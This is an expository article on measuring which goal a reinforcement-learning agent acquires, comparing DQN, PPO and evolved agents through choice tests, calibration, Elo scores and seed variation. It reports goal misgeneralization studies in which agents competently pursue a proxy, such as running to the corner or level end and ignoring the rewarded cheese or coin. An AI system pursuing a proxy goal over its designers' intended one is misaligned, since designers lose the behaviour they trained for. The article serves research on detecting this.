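# Measuring which goal a trained agent has acquired, across different learning algorithms

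## What it means to compare the goals of agents trained by different algorithms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of what happens there, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The experimenter chooses the reward, but the trained agent may pursue something else, because different goals can earn the same reward in the training environments. Which goal the agent acquires may depend on the learning algorithm, the rule that turns experience and reward into behaviour. Testing whether it does requires a way of measuring an agent's goal that stays the same across algorithms.

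Suppose an experimenter trains three agents on mazes where reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. One agent learns by DQN (deep Q-network), which predicts how much reward each action will lead to. Another learns by PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The third comes from an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a network's weights and moves towards the better ones. All three end up reaching the cheese in nearly every maze, but the experimenter can't tell from these mazes whether each agent seeks the cheese or the corner, because the cheese is always in the corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the PPO part of this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the cheese, the agents went to the corner anyway. They did not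 test agents trained by DQN or an evolution strategy.

### Rewards, values and goals

A policy maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and a value is an expected return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) defines the two usual kinds of value. The state value is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The environment determines the reward, whereas a value is a forecast, and a network's forecasts can be badly wrong in mazes unlike those it was trained on.

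The acquired goal is the outcome that a trained agent's behaviour serves to bring about, and it may differ from the reward. Candidate goals are the outcomes that the experimenter considers as possible acquired goals, here the cheese and the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, with no further tuning. This definition does not require the network to contain any representation of the goal, and it allows several goals to fit at once. In the training mazes, both candidate goals fit the behaviour of all three agents.

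Telling the two goals apart requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training and test environments, such as moving the cheese away from the corner. If the experimenter intended the agent to seek cheese but it runs competently to the corner instead, this is goal misgeneralization. An agent may also lose its competence under the shift. When Shah and colleagues vertically flipped an agent's view of a three-dimensional world, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, and it makes little sense to ask which goal it was pursuing.

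An agent's behaviour depends on its action rule as well as its values. If the left corridor leads to the cheese and the right one to the corner, a network might assign them action values of 1.0 and 0.8 (invented numbers). An agent that always takes the best action goes left every time. Many agents instead follow an epsilon-greedy rule, which picks an action at random with a small probability epsilon and otherwise takes the best one. With epsilon at 0.1 and two corridors, the agent goes left 95% of the time. A softmax rule samples each action in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The agent goes left 88% of the time at τ = 0.1, but only 55% at τ = 1. The values are the same in every case, yet someone counting left turns could conclude anything from near-indifference to a complete preference for the cheese.

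### What each algorithm leaves behind

Action-value methods learn Q and derive behaviour from it. Q-learning tries to learn the values of the best possible policy. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN approximates them with a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the network takes screen images as input and has one output for each action. During training the agent acted epsilon-greedily, with epsilon falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, but it learned the values of the greedy policy. The scale of these values is partly an engineering decision, because Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They point out that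 the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

A policy-gradient method with a critic adjusts the policy directly. After a batch of play, it compares the return that followed each action with the critic's prediction for that state, and makes the better-than-expected actions more probable. PPO's objective removes the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) got its best scores with a limit of 20% in either direction. The policy and critic may share weights or sit in separate networks, so the label "PPO agent" does not specify an architecture. The two can also disagree. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay beside the end wall, then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to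 positions just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The goal inferred from the critic may therefore differ from the goal of the behaviour.

Entropy-regularised methods, of which soft actor-critic is the best known, reward the agent for randomness as well as for results. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. PPO can also include an entropy bonus to aid exploration, but soft actor-critic adds the bonus to the return, so it is designed to optimise entropy as well as reward. The best policy under this objective is exactly the softmax rule, with τ as the weight on entropy. Action values also include future entropy, so if two squares lead to the same cheese equally soon, the one with more ways of getting there has the higher value.

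Model-based planners use a model of how the environment responds to actions, either learned or supplied by the programmer, to try out sequences of actions before acting. Some also learn a model of the reward, which is the closest thing to an explicit goal in any of these families, since researchers can move the cheese in a maze and check where the model predicts reward. However, the agent's behaviour depends on both the reward model and the search, and a shallow search may never reach the square where the model predicts the most reward.

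Evolution strategies do not use values. As Majid and colleagues describe it, the algorithm creates a population of candidate solutions, combines some of them, adds random noise, scores each result for fitness and keeps the best for the next round. Here a candidate is a full set of network weights, and its fitness is the reward it collects. The algorithm uses no critic and no backpropagation, the procedure by which the other methods pass errors back through a network. The trained agent consists of unlabelled weights that map observations to actions.

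Local learning rules are designed to resemble how a brain might learn. Each connection changes according to the recent activity of the two units it joins, multiplied by a signal broadcast to the whole network, typically the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Errors are not propagated backwards through the network. Training produces a set of weights and at most a running estimate of reward.

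| Family | What remains to measure | What its numbers mean | Common action rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value methods (DQN) | An action value for every action | Expected return of the best policy, in the units of the training reward | Best action, or best with random slips |
| Policy gradient with a critic (PPO) | A policy and a critic | Action probabilities; expected return from a state under the current policy | Sampling from the policy |
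| Entropy-regularised methods | A policy and action values | Expected return plus a bonus for randomness | Softmax |
| Model-based planners | A transition model, sometimes a reward model | Predicted next states and predicted rewards | Best action that the search finds |
| Evolution strategies | Weights alone | No built-in meaning beyond the choice of action | Set by the network's designer |
| Local learning rules | Weights, at most a reward estimate | Recent average reward, if anything | Set by the network's designer |

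There is some reason to expect differences between learning algorithms to affect how agents behave. In *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Milano and Nolfi (2022) compared PPO with an evolution strategy from OpenAI, choosing the pair as the most similar members of their families. The agents still learned qualitatively different strategies on benchmark control problems, and the form of the reward function affected the two methods differently. However, the study examined behaviour and performance, and agents can behave differently while pursuing the same goal, as when two robots walk to the same place with different gaits.

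### What a fair measure has to do

A measure that compares the three maze agents must first apply to all of them. The value the critic assigns to the cheese does not, because the evolved agent has no critic. For the DQN agent, the highest action value could be used instead, but it estimates the return of the best policy, while the critic estimates the return of the current one. The experimenter would therefore be comparing different quantities even between DQN and PPO.

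The measure must also give the same result for agents with the same goal, even if they differ in other ways. Differences in competence cause the most trouble. An agent that wanders at random will often bump into cheese near its starting square and seldom find a far corner, so counting which it reaches first would misclassify it as a cheese-seeker. Algorithms do differ this much in competence. In the environment of *A learning gap between neuroscience and reinforcement learning* (2021), a random agent reaches the reward about half the time. DQN and its extension Rainbow failed to learn there, and PPO did very poorly, so raw counts of rewards reached would have meant little without the 50% baseline. Langosco and colleagues took a similar precaution in CoinRun by calculating how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident.

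The measure also should not change with how randomly an agent acts, for the reason given in the junction example, but this is difficult to achieve. Doubling both the action values and the temperature of a softmax agent leaves every choice probability unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a strong goal followed loosely from a weak goal followed closely, and researchers need a convention for whether "strength" refers to the size of the action values or to how closely the agent follows them. Network layout matters too for any measure that uses a network's internal activations. A predictor that takes the cheese's position from a particular layer of one network has no obvious counterpart in a network with half as many layers.

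### Two kinds of comparability

We use two working definitions of comparability. A measure has ordinal comparability if it ranks the candidate goals correctly for every agent, whatever algorithm trained it. It has numerical comparability if the same score means the same strength of goal in every agent, so that the difference between the PPO agent's score and the DQN agent's is meaningful. Ordinal comparability is enough to establish that one agent seeks cheese and another the corner, but a claim that PPO produces stronger corner-seeking than DQN requires numerical comparability.

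Both definitions take after an idea from psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, where the worry is that a test may work differently for different groups of people. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, began from the results of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests. A few underlying abilities explained most of the pattern, but the model fitted fully only when he let the sexes differ on particular tests in ways that those abilities did not account for. Let X be the observed scores, W the underlying trait and V whatever defines the groups. Adopting a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh, Meredith calls X measurement invariant with respect to V if

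F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v,

where F is the probability distribution of the scores. Once one knows a person's trait, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction of the score. For trained agents, put the reading in place of X, the acquired goal in place of W and the learning algorithm in place of V. Among agents that seek cheese equally strongly, the readings of those from DQN should then have the same distribution as the readings of those from evolution.

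The definition allows the groups to differ in the trait. Meredith assumes that trait and group are related, and a measure can be invariant even if DQN mostly produces agents that seek the corner and evolution mostly produces agents that seek the cheese. But his theorem on checking invariance group by group compares two groups only at trait levels that occur in both. If every DQN agent sought the corner and every evolved agent sought the cheese, an experimenter could not tell a difference in goals from a fault in the measure. Meredith also warns that a measure that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a measure that is invariant between DQN and PPO at one network size may not be at another.

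A simple linear model shows what can go wrong. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which applies Meredith's definition to language models, writes a score as X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the trait, α an offset, λ the sensitivity of the score to the trait (its "loading") and ε noise. If loadings are equal in all groups, a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in scores everywhere. Psychometricians call this metric invariance. If the offsets are also equal, the invariance is scalar, and people with the same trait get the same expected score whatever their group. Numerical comparability corresponds roughly to scalar invariance. Ordinal comparability requires less, since an offset that raises an agent's cheese score and its corner score by the same amount doesn't change their order. An offset that favours one candidate can change the order, as when clumsiness favours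 nearby cheese. Noise matters even where averages agree. Meredith's weaker form of invariance requires equal spread as well as equal means, because individuals in a group with more scatter are misjudged more often. PPO agents that sample their actions could be such a group.

Tests designed for people often fail these checks. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, report that strict forms of invariance rarely hold and that researchers often compare group averages anyway. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compared Black and White Americans in four survey datasets and found that scalar invariance failed in all four. There is less reason to expect invariance between DQN agents and evolved agents, which aren't built alike in the way that members of one species are. Sühr and colleagues conclude that invariance can't be assumed even between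 two language models.

### Calibration on agents whose goal is known

Psychologists cannot create people with a known level of authoritarianism, so they put groups on a common scale using anchor items, which are questions they expect to work the same way in every group. Experimenters can do better with trained agents by creating some whose goals are known. For each algorithm, they would train some agents on mazes with the cheese at a random spot, so that only the cheese predicts the reward, and others on mazes with the reward in the top-right corner and the cheese scattered as a distraction. They would then apply the measure to both groups and check whether the readings for each goal agree across algorithms. This design also provides the overlap that Meredith's theorem requires.

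Suppose the measure is the share of test mazes in which an agent reaches the cheese before the corner, and calibration gives these invented averages:

| Algorithm | Known cheese-seekers | Known corner-seekers | Position of a raw reading of 0.65 between corner (0) and cheese (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| PPO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

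A threshold of 0.5 correctly separates cheese-seekers from corner-seekers among the DQN and PPO agents, although raw scores from the two algorithms can't be compared directly. The threshold fails for the evolved agents, where a known corner-seeker scores 0.60 and is misclassified as a cheese-seeker. The last column corrects for this by showing where each score falls between the averages for known corner-seekers and known cheese-seekers trained by the same algorithm.

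Dividing each group's scores by that group's own reference value does not by itself make the groups comparable. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system that evolves variants of several learning algorithms, normalises fitness within each algorithm family. According to its documentation, the resulting scores are not comparable across families, whereas raw returns on the same task are. The calibrated scale is better only because its end points mean the same thing for every algorithm, and that depends on the experimenter being right about the goals treated as known.

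Randomising the cheese's position slightly may not be enough to produce a calibration agent with a known goal. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, their agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A goal is also known only relative to a list of candidates. The same group trained agents to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents mostly chose the gem. Random placement had ruled out position as the goal, but it had not separated colour from shape. Finally, an agent that hasn't learned its task has no goal to know, so a calibration agent must be shown to solve new mazes before its measurement is used.

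Partial versions of the procedure exist. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes of a game in which shields are useful only while monsters are present, then tested it on long episodes, where the monsters soon disappear. They compared it with a random agent and with an agent trained on long episodes, which had learned to do without shields once the monsters were gone. The short-episode agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the long-episode one. These reference agents differed in their training episodes but not in their learning algorithm, so the comparison does not test whether the yardstick works across algorithms.

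Calibrating a measure with two known points also works only if the reading rises linearly between them. Checking this would require agents with an intermediate goal of known strength. Rewarding cheese and corner equally might not produce them, because one algorithm might produce agents that divide their visits evenly, while another might produce agents that settle on whichever target they found first. The experimenter would need an already calibrated measure to tell which had happened.

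## Choice tests in environments that separate the possible goals

In a choice test, the experimenter puts the candidate goals in different places and records which one the agent reaches first. The test relies only on behaviour, so the same one can be given to a DQN agent, a PPO agent and an evolved agent. The results can still differ for reasons unrelated to the agents' goals, such as how randomly the agents act or which seed the experimenter used.

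### How a choice test works

The experimenter first lists features that always occurred together in training, such as the cheese and the top-right corner, and then builds environments that separate them. Moving the cheese is not always enough, because if the only path to the corner runs through the cheese's new square, an agent with either goal will reach the cheese first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers such cases. In the paper, the true goal is the one the designer intended, and a proxy goal is one that calls for similar behaviour in training. A level (one generated environment) is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. A choice test ideally needs a stricter condition, because even in a distinguishing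 level some of the best routes to the corner may pass through the cheese, and an agent seeking the corner might happen to take one.

The experimenter then switches off learning, runs the agent in many such levels and records which candidate it reaches first. Episodes in which the agent reaches neither, because it got stuck or ran out of time, need to be counted separately. Suppose one agent reaches the cheese in 76% of episodes, the corner in 19% and neither in 5%, while another reaches them in 40%, 10% and 50% (invented numbers). Both choose the cheese four times as often as the corner. The second agent's cheese rate is lower because it more often fails to reach either candidate, so comparing cheese rates alone would understate its preference for cheese.

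It also helps to check that the agent can reach each candidate goal when the other is absent. Otherwise, an agent that can't navigate to the cheese could be mistaken for one that prefers the corner. Similarly, Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization to apply only if the agent can still achieve the intended goal in the test environment.

An agent may also step on one object by accident on its way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened in their small mazes by adding an invisible object. Agents heading for a visible line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. Agents trained to reach a red line chose it over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these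 agents may have perceived the other lines as walls. A choice rate can therefore reflect both attraction to one object and avoidance of the other.

### CoinRun and the first mazes

Langosco and colleagues used such tests to give what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

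Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that ignored the coin would have. The coin may therefore still have had some influence on them, although "move right" describes most of their behaviour. Recording only the more common outcome would have hidden this.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could also be trying either to reach the end wall or just to move right, and moving the coin does not separate these two goals. The experiment with the permeable wall was in effect a second choice test, and it ruled out the wall because the agents walked straight through it. A choice test can only separate candidate goals that the experimenter thought to put in different places.

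The cheese maze gave a similar result. A third environment separated two activities, collecting keys and opening chests, instead of two places. Agents used the keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of the keys. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

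In the test that set colour against shape, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 episodes and excludes those where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found a fault in this test. The game drew each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank the image to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In the levels they sampled, the line disappeared completely about half of the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many episodes the agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the yellow line.

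### One test, three ways of choosing training levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied a single test to agents from three training methods, which is closer to what a comparison of learning algorithms would require. The methods differ in how they choose training levels. Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution. The other two methods favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. Robust prioritized level replay stores the highest-regret levels found so far and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce more like them.

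The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept the proxy-seeking policy. A method that seeks out high-regret levels would instead keep presenting the agent with the levels on which this policy fails. The argument shows only that training on the fixed distribution can produce a proxy-seeking policy. Which near-optimal policy an agent learns may depend on its learning algorithm, network and seed, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model such biases.

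They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three grid-world environments, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They measured success at the true goal by average return over 512 steps, rather than by counting first arrivals. A low return could mean that the agent pursued the proxy goal or that it was incompetent, so they also scored the agents on the proxy goal. Agents trained by domain randomization scored well on it.

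In two of the environments, a maze with cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the third, where a dish marked the cheese's usual position, about 1% was enough. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese at 1%. Agents trained with ACCEL pursued the true goal in every environment at every positive share tested when the researchers supplied the best possible return on each level. ACCEL then estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return from that figure. When it instead used the best return achieved so far on the level, it did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance on levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated how much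 better the agent could have done there.

In one part of the study, the researchers isolated the effect of the cheese's position by moving only the cheese and keeping the walls and starting square fixed. This gave 122 versions of one maze, and they mapped each agent's return by cheese position. The map shows where in the maze the agent still finds the cheese, which an average over random mazes would not show.

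All the agents used PPO and the same network design. Only the choice of levels and the way of estimating regret differed, so the study compares training environments rather than learning algorithms. It therefore avoids the difficulties of comparing PPO agents with agents trained by DQN or evolution, which have different outputs and action rules.

### From choices to scores

An experimenter can report a percentage when there are two candidate goals, but giving each candidate a score is more useful when there are many. Brown and Young (2026) did this for 298 agents, all trained with PPO, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The agents moved through random 8 by 8 mazes, which they saw as colour images. In training, each maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching it gave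 a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. The 298 agents include variants trained with a distractor object that gave no reward.

For testing, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent for 100 episodes on each pair (27,600 episodes per agent) and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

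They then fitted Elo scores, which come from the rating of chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the model sets the probability of choosing object A over object B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

In natural units, the gap between A's score and its competitor's is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to A. Brown and Young also counted "neither" as a competitor, and split each three-way result into three two-way contests by leaving out one outcome at a time and rescaling the other two. The agent above that reached the cheese in 40% of episodes, the corner in 10% and neither in 50% would score ln(40/50) = −0.22 for the cheese and ln(10/50) = −1.61 for the corner, with "neither" set at zero. The more competent agent, with 76%, 19% and 5%, would score 2.72 and 1.34. The gap between cheese and corner is 1.39 for both agents because they share the same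 preference, but their individual scores also depend on competence.

A single score per object only makes sense if the agent's choices are consistent. If it preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could reproduce its choices. Brown and Young checked this by fitting scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, which are too close to a tie to show a clear preference. Brown and Young call this result non-trivial because nothing in the training objective requires an agent to choose consistently between objects in unfamiliar mazes.

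However, a consistent ranking could have causes other than a goal. Black objects had the lowest average scores, even among agents trained on a black goal, and the maze walls were also black. The agents may have had difficulty telling black objects from walls, which would lower the scores as consistently as a real lack of interest would.

Shape mattered more than colour overall, and crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more with their gem and line. Both groups used PPO, but with different networks, images and objects, any of which could explain the difference. If one group had used DQN, readers might have attributed the difference to the algorithm.

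### The effect of earlier training

Brown and Young mainly studied how an agent's training history affects its later choices. One agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses. The same pattern held on average across all the two-stage agents. But when the two goals shared a feature, the result was different. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

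They explain both effects with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix describing how readily each feature is learned and how much it is confused with others. The probability that the agent reaches the object, when the only alternative is reaching nothing, is P = e^v / (1 + e^v). The model then simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

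J = P + τh(P),

where h is entropy and τ sets how much randomness remains. The slope of J is proportional to 1 − τv, so w stops changing when the value of the training goal reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from wherever the first one stopped.

A simple case shows why this produces the two effects. Suppose 1/τ is 1.4, S treats all features equally without confusing them, and every feature's value starts at zero. Training on red crosses has to raise the combined value of red and cross to 1.4, and it divides the increase equally between them.

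| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the second row, blue and diamonds keep their value because nothing in the later training reduces it. In the third row, red is already worth 0.70 when the second stage begins, so the value of a red cross has to rise by only another 0.70. That increase is split equally between red and crosses, so crosses end up with half their usual value.

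The full model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. They measured its error by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect prediction. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing all three outcomes equally and 0.092 for scores fitted to each agent separately. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stages matter. A version that left out only the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. A model fitted to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378 for guessing.

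It is unknown whether these results carry over to other algorithms. Brown and Young used one algorithm, PPO, and one architecture, and they name action-value methods such as DQN as important future work. They attribute the stronger effect of shape to the type of network. If they are right, a DQN agent with the same network should rank the features similarly, and a model fitted to PPO agents should predict the DQN agent's choices. Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained their agents with PPO. None of these studies used choice tests to compare agents trained on the same reward with different learning algorithms.

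### The same preference under different action rules

Without such a test, we can still work out how the scores would differ. Suppose a PPO agent samples its actions and chooses the cheese over the corner in 80% of episodes. Its score gap is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. A DQN agent with the same preference that always takes its highest-valued action would choose the cheese every time, so its gap, ln(1/0), would be infinite.

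The junction from the earlier example, where the corridor to the cheese has an action value of 1.0 and the corridor to the corner 0.8, shows how far the score can move while the values stay the same:

| Action rule | Share of choices for the cheese | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.144 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 88% | 2.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 2.94 |
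| Always the best action | 100% | Infinite |

The cheese ranks first in every row, so the order of the goals can still be compared across agents here, but the size of the gap cannot be compared between agents with different action rules. Under the softmax rule, the gap is the difference in action values divided by the temperature. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it depends only on epsilon, so an agent that valued the corner at 0.99 instead of 0.8 would still go left 95% of the time and have a gap of 2.94.

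Software will report a finite gap even when an agent always makes the same choice, but the size of the gap may depend on how many episodes the experimenter runs. A common correction adds half an episode to each count to avoid dividing by zero. An agent that chooses the cheese in all of 100 episodes then has a gap of ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.30. If the same agent chooses the cheese in all of 1,000 episodes, the gap rises to 7.60.

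In random mazes, even an agent that never acts randomly may choose the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending on which is closer. How much distance matters depends on the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay during training. Suppose an agent has learned accurate values and gets twice as much reward from the cheese as from the corner. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Brown and Young used, it should go to the corner if the corner is at least 14 steps closer, since 0.95 to the power of 14 is just under one half. With 0.999, which Langosco and colleagues used, the corner would have to be almost 700 steps closer. An experiment comparing DQN with PPO therefore needs to use the same discount factor for both, or to place the cheese and the corner at equal distances from the start.

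The simplest way to match the action rules is to make every agent take its best action, which is the most probable action for a PPO agent and the one with the highest output for an evolved agent. This requires no temperature, which helps because the outputs of an evolved network have no natural scale. But a PPO agent trained with sampling may rely on some randomness to get out of dead ends, and without it may walk back and forth between two squares until time runs out. These failures should appear in the "neither" count. Another option is to have every agent take its best action but with the same rate of random slips. This lets all of them escape from loops, although an agent at a junction can recover from a slip more easily in some mazes than in others.

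Setting the score for "neither" to zero also doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Young write that this keeps their scores comparable across agents, and it may do so reasonably well for agents with the same network, algorithm and amount of training. But the zero point depends on how often an agent fails to reach anything in 200 steps. An agent that slips often may bump into objects it would otherwise have ignored, which raises all of their scores. An agent that gets stuck in loops will have lower scores for every object. The differences between objects' scores are safer to compare across agents than the scores themselves, provided that the agents' action rules match.

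### Different seeds, different goals

Even two agents trained by the same algorithm on the same reward can choose differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed this with a simpler version of the colour-and-shape test. It used mazes of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible in the agent's view. Training one agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes in total.

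In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents with PPO to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. The researchers checked competence by average episode length, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, but several had no preference while remaining fully competent. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. A researcher who had trained only one agent could have reported a preference for colour or for shape, depending on the seed.

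One proposed explanation is that the agents were relying on individual colour channels rather than choosing between colour and shape. A network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green grid will detect a green line but not a red one, so it will appear to prefer shape in the test with the green line and colour in the test with the red line. In support of this, agents trained on plain black backgrounds split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second.

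That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one grid, and expected them all to generalize the same way. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split about evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

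When comparing algorithms, the agents should at least receive the same images. If the DQN agent sees the mazes in greyscale and the PPO agent sees them in colour, a difference in their choices may come from the input rather than the algorithm. The candidate goals also need to match what the network receives. The experimenters treated "yellow" as one candidate, for example, although the network received it as two separate signals.

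Variation between seeds also determines how many agents an experimenter needs. Suppose 4 out of 5 PPO agents seek the cheese, but only 2 out of 5 DQN agents do. Given 6 cheese-seekers among 10 agents, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the algorithms at least this unevenly. That would happen 52% of the time (p = 0.52), so the result is no evidence of a difference. With the same proportions but 50 agents per algorithm (40 cheese-seekers against 20), the probability falls below 1 in 10,000.

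Running more episodes does not solve this problem. If each of the five agents plays 1,000 mazes, the experimenter knows precisely what those five agents do, but still has only five outcomes of training with that algorithm. The 102 episodes behind the 89% figure for the yellow gem have the same limitation. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent across several seeds, but the later results with 100 agents show how much variation a handful of seeds can miss.

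If 80% of the agents trained with one algorithm seek cheese and 40% of those trained with another do, an experimenter needs roughly 27 agents per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the experimenter needs just over 100 per algorithm. Training 200 agents would take about 130 hours of GPU time in the simplified mazes and 8,000 hours in the original ones, if DQN took as long as PPO.

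Averages can also hide differences between algorithms. Suppose half of the agents from one algorithm fully prefer the cheese and half fully prefer the corner, while every agent from another algorithm is indifferent. With the 20% accident rate from the small mazes, agents in the first group choose the cheese either 80% or 20% of the time, and agents in the second choose it 50% of the time. Both groups average 50%, so the experimenter should show the result for each agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did.

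Rare goals are much harder to compare. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If a goal appears in 1 out of 500 training runs, an experiment with 50 agents has less than a 10% chance of including an agent with that goal. A 95% chance would require about 1,500 agents per algorithm.

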